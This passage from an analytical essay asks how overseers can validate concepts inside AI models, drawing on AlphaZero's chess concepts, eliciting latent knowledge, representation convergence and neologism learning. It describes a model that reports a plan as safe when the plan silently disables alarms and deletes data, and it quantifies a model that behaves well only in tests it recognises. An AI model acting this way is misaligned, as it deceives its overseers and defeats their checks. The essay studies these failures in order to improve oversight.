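$$\min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Bigr\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Bigr\rVert^2,$$

where the $u_i$ are those main directions. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. The team kept concepts whose score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. The second filter is only indirect evidence of novelty, because grandmasters may know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

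Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles, then solved new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
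| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 between concepts. With that larger error, the gain would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 at best, but the evidence would be much weaker than the reported figures suggest.

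In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterward. Nobody gave the grandmasters a name or description for the concept, and Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. People may therefore be able to learn part of a concept from examples before anyone can put it into words.

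The improvement may not have come from the concepts, though. The grandmasters might have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero, or the second round's puzzles might have been easier. The team assigned puzzles to the rounds at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with four puzzles per concept the difficulty could easily differ by chance. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. That makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a player who scored 0 of 12 presumably wasn't looking for the right ones.

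The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions. The team had included this control for the student networks, and those trained on concept positions did better than those trained on random ones. But they also did better when tested on random positions, so the concept positions may simply have been better teaching material, which could also be true for people.

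A better experiment would teach each grandmaster some concepts, then test them on both those and concepts they had not studied. Learning a concept should help more with puzzles that use it than with other puzzles. If half of the observed gain came from general practice, players would solve about 47% of the puzzles on concepts they had studied and 36% of the others. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 310 puzzles of each kind, so the experiment would need many more than four players, probably including some below world-champion level.

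## Overseeing AI systems whose concepts differ from ours

Suppose an AI system maintains a company's computer network, and an engineer has to approve each plan before the system carries it out. The engineer asks the system whether a plan is safe, meaning that no customer will lose data. The system may have no internal category for that. It may instead have a category for plans that set off no alarms, because that category helped it predict results during training. For routine work the two categories contain nearly the same plans, so the system's answers would usually be right. But a plan that switches off an alarm and then deletes customers' files also sets off no alarms, so the system could call it safe.

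A doctor who doubts a disease subtype found by machine learning can ignore it and examine the patient, but an engineer overseeing an AI system can't make a similar direct check if the system's plan is too complicated to follow.

### Translating between two models of the world

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people, but placing a fake picture in front of the camera would also produce a good video. To predict that video, the predictor must represent the tampering in its internal activity. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter" that reads this activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still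 there?"

People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, and two very different reporters would learn to give those answers:

$$\text{direct translator: } h=f(z),\qquad \text{human simulator: } h=\arg\max_{h'}P_{\text{human}}(h'\mid v,a).$$

Here $h$ is the answer in human terms, such as where the diamond is, and $z$ is the predictor's internal activity. The function $f$ translates $z$ into $h$. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, $f$ could search those points for a diamond. The human simulator instead predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video $v$ and the actions $a$.

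| Scene | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Yes | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| Obvious theft | Yes | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Theft hidden by a fake picture | No | "Gone" | "Still there" |

More training examples of the first two kinds can't separate the reporters. An ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues use the term ontology identification for finding $f$ when the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one.

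They consider several ways to favour the direct translator. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the size of that model is fixed, while the translation $f$ may grow as the predictor becomes more detailed. If simulating a person takes a million parameters and translation takes 100,000, the penalty selects the translator. If translation takes ten million for a larger predictor, the penalty selects the simulator. They see more hope in penalising slow reporters, because a translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, but they found a possible counterexample to that as well.

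These counterexamples describe possible systems and aren't evidence that real ones work this way. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that would work even in the worst case. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, which have no neat description, than about an AI that represents the world as atoms while people think in solid objects.

### How far the concepts will diverge

The researcher John Wentworth expects AI systems' concepts to overlap a lot with ours. His natural abstraction hypothesis, which LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* quotes, is that only a small amount of information about most systems matters far away from them, and that many kinds of mind will learn to summarise that information with roughly the same concepts. In a gas, for example, chaos soon wipes out the details of each molecule's motion, but the average energy still helps to predict the gas's later state.

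*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of this for two agents that make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin thousands of times and splits the record into two halves, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Anyone can estimate the coin's bias, $R$, very closely from either half alone, and once they know $R$, one half reveals nothing more about the other.

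Now suppose another agent explains the tosses with some variable $M$ that also makes the halves independent. Ignoring small estimation errors,

$$R=f(X_1)=g(X_2)\quad\text{and}\quad X_1\perp X_2\mid M .$$

Given $M$, $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent, yet they are always equal. This is possible only if neither varies once $M$ is known, so $M$ must determine the bias. The other agent therefore has the concept, perhaps in another form. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions guarantee a translation.

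The guarantee doesn't cover the hidden theft. If the fake picture is perfect, no part of the video shows whether the diamond is there, so the first property fails in the case that matters. "Safe" is harder still, because it depends partly on what people value. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) formalised several of Wentworth's earlier results and criticised both the programme's progress and its relevance to AI safety.

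The platonic representation hypothesis is a similar claim about existing neural networks. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. One way to test this is to take 1,000 captioned photographs and find each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. If three of the ten match on average, the score is 0.3, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

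Another common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities at once:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}},$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ in one model, after centring, and $L_{ij}$ is their similarity in the other.

Larger models can score higher on CKA even if they have nothing in common. Every item resembles itself in every model, and these self-similarities contribute more to the score when models represent each item with a longer list of numbers. If two models represented $n$ items with unrelated random lists of $d$ numbers, CKA would be about $d/(d+n)$. With 1,000 items, that is 0.5 for lists of 1,000 numbers and 0.8 for lists of 4,000. The inflation should be smaller in real models because their activity is less evenly spread. The same kind of error produced the depression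 biotypes' correlations of 0.99.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this with a null model that shuffles the items. They also corrected for comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match, which gives two 30-layer models 900 chances to agree. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared after these corrections, while the rise in matching neighbours remained. Larger models agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not much more about how far apart the items are.

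In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the way the correction handles the best match across layers can itself remove the trend. It is therefore still an open question whether models converge on more than which items are neighbours.

Other results limit what the convergence could mean. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA similarity score of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between untrained ones. A raw score of 0.6 is therefore poor evidence of shared learning. The difference doesn't prove that training drives concepts apart, because untrained networks may look alike simply by passing on similarities already in the text. The trained models were also most similar while processing their input and less similar while working towards an answer.

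*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that matching patterns may be spurious correlations and suggests studying how a model uses its representations in a task.

The neighbour results are good evidence that models will share many everyday human concepts, such as dogs and houses. They are much weaker evidence that models will share our concept of "safe". Most of these models also learned from text and photographs that people made, so they may be converging on a human view of the world rather than the only sensible one. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and researchers found that it had both familiar human concepts and some that seemed new. Overseers should probably expect a similar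 mixture in the systems they oversee.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts, which they think will differ more from human ones as machines surpass people. When researchers find a signal that tracks positive and negative opinions, they tend to call it "sentiment" and assume it matches the human idea. A label such as "sentiment-M" would remind them that it may not. People could explain many machine concepts in existing words, but Hewitt and colleagues note that conversation would be clumsy if people had to describe a house each time instead of saying "house".

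The researchers also show how to teach a language model a new word. The model stores each word as a list of numbers. They add a list for the new word, put the word into prompts, and adjust the list until the model gives the kind of response they want. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

Researchers tried to capture the Google model Gemma's concept of a good answer in a new word. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to request "extremely" good answers, Gemma scored the results at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Answers requested as "extremely not" good scored 3.2, and in one of them the model refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. The word had some effect, but a gap of 0.6 points leaves much of Gemma's concept of a good answer unexplained.

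The follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), trained words for seven simple kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones. On average the words moved Gemma 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The team then asked Gemma what each word meant, had another model condense the replies into a description, and replaced the word in the prompt with that description. The descriptions moved Gemma 83% of the way.

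Some of the synonyms Gemma suggested would have meant nothing to a person. For example, it suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. People could still test this synonym by asking for "a lack answer". That request cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

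A description can pass this test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it made Gemma's answers more wrong than the training examples. It included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. Those replies are wrong, but they aren't what most people mean by a wrong answer. A description of "safe" could fail in the same way, by producing plans that score as safe for a reason nobody intended.

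All seven concepts were also ones that people already had. The closest to an unfamiliar concept was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The word gives people some control over this property, but they would still need to find out what the answers have in common.

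### What an overseer should ask

Suppose researchers find a direction in the network-maintenance system's activity that is high for safe plans, and the company proposes to skip human review whenever it is high. The clinical cases suggest these steps, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Write down which decision the concept will inform and what result would rule it out.
2. Run the same search on data with nothing to find.
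3. Repeat the search from scratch on new cases.
4. Test cases in which rival meanings of the concept give different answers.
5. Compare the concept with simpler measurements.
6. Test whether using it leads to better decisions.

For step 1, the company might decide to drop the idea if the direction misses more than one in twenty of the plans that lose data.

The researchers have records of 400 finished plans. If the system represents each plan with 2,000 numbers, some direction will almost certainly separate the safe plans from the others perfectly, even after the researchers shuffle the outcomes. They would discover this in step 2, and would then count only scores on plans held back from the search. In step 3, they should search new plans for a direction and check whether it agrees with the old one. Applying the old direction to new plans is an easier test, just as reusing the SENECA centroids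 was an easier test in sepsis.

Step 4 matters most here. The 400 plans divide as follows:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No data lost | 350 | 10 |
| Data lost | 2 | 38 |

A direction that tracked only alarms would be right about the safety of 388 of the 400 plans (97%) and wrong about the other 12. The team should build many more plans like those 12 in a copy of the network, especially ones that lose data silently. If the direction is high for those, "safe" is the wrong name for it. It may still be useful under an accurate name such as "quiet", alongside a separate check on whether the plan changes the alarms.

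In step 5, a short checklist might work just as well, covering, for instance, whether a plan deletes files or changes alarm settings. In diabetes, simple measurements predicted patients' responses to drugs better than the subtypes did.

For step 6, the company could keep human review for every plan and randomly choose which reviewers see the direction's reading. If 1% of plans normally lose data and the reading halved that rate, the trial would need about 4,700 plans in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Even if the reading helped reviewers, the company would need a separate trial to find out whether it could drop human review.

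An overseer may not need to know why the concept works. London's argument about drugs applies here, but only after step 6 has succeeded and only to plans like those in the trial.

### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

Doctors agree on which patients died within 28 days, but engineers may disagree about whether a two-hour outage makes a plan unsafe, and people disagree far more about the effects of a policy or a news feed. The records can also be wrong. If a plan deletes files and fools the monitoring software, the company will record that no data was lost, and every later test will count the system's mistake as a success, so training could favour a human simulator.

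The worst outcomes may be too rare to measure. If a system has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, all under conditions like those in actual use.

Retraining can also make a validated concept invalid. Christiano and colleagues liken a direct translator to a dictionary, which might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. If training changes what those variables represent, the dictionary produces gibberish. Human biology changes slowly enough that a drug trial usually remains relevant for years. If it changed as often as software does, a trial like PANTHER, which should take more than three years, would be useless. Overseers can repeat the quicker steps after each update, but a concept that passes the old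 tests can fail on new kinds of plan, much as one of the ARDS formulas may have failed in patients with blood cancer.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Patients sometimes change their habits during a trial, but their genes don't. Suppose a model would choose a harmful plan in 5% of real cases, recognises 90% of tests, and behaves well in every test it recognises. Its measured failure rate would then be

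$$0.05\times(1-0.9)=0.005,$$

or one-tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. Researchers could look for an internal signal that means "this is a test" and suppress it, but they would have to validate that concept too. Unannounced checks on real work avoid some of the problem, though nobody can try out truly dangerous plans that way.

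### When discovery is faster than testing

Clinical validation is slow, and AI can now produce candidates much faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced that AI agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system contains an enzyme of a type that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review.

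The finding has passed some of the tests that apply to a new category. The repeats are easy to count, and Anthropic's scientists found that they are transcribed into separate short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection. This evidence came from outside the original DNA search. But the team had not yet shown that the enzyme was active. The system's function was unknown in early October, and Anthropic's page still described it as unknown after an update late that month.

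In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues attribute the agents' recognition of the pattern to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. People could check that concept easily because they already knew how to look for repeats, but they have no similar shortcut for finding out what the enzyme does.

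It is also unclear how independent the discovery was. Mario Rodríguez Mestre told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he didn't allege deliberate copying (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, according to a New York Times story republished in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The agreement between the two teams amounts to replication if they worked independently, but it is weaker evidence if information passed between them.

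Other fields may face the same imbalance. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. But a longer list of untested ideas isn't necessarily bad if researchers test the best ones first.

AI can also speed up testing by designing experiments, analysing results and discarding weak candidates before laboratory work begins, but the backlog of untested ideas shrinks only if testing outpaces discovery. If a laboratory has 10 new ideas a month and tests 8, its backlog grows by 2 a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas and raises testing by half, the laboratory tests 12 of 20 and its backlog grows by 8 a month. In Abdullahi's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, an account of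 a later Anthropic project, laboratory work remains the "dividing line" between a convincing AI result and a real discovery.

The reply is stronger for concepts inside AI models than for enzymes or patients. Researchers can copy a model, change one feature and run thousands of trials overnight. AI agents could therefore do most of steps 2 to 5 quickly, though they would still have to wait to see the long-term effects of a decision.

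If models do converge, an AI tester may share the first model's tendency to treat quiet plans as safe, and its approval would then add little evidence. Overseers could measure this overlap by giving both models plans with known hidden failures and counting how often they miss the same ones.
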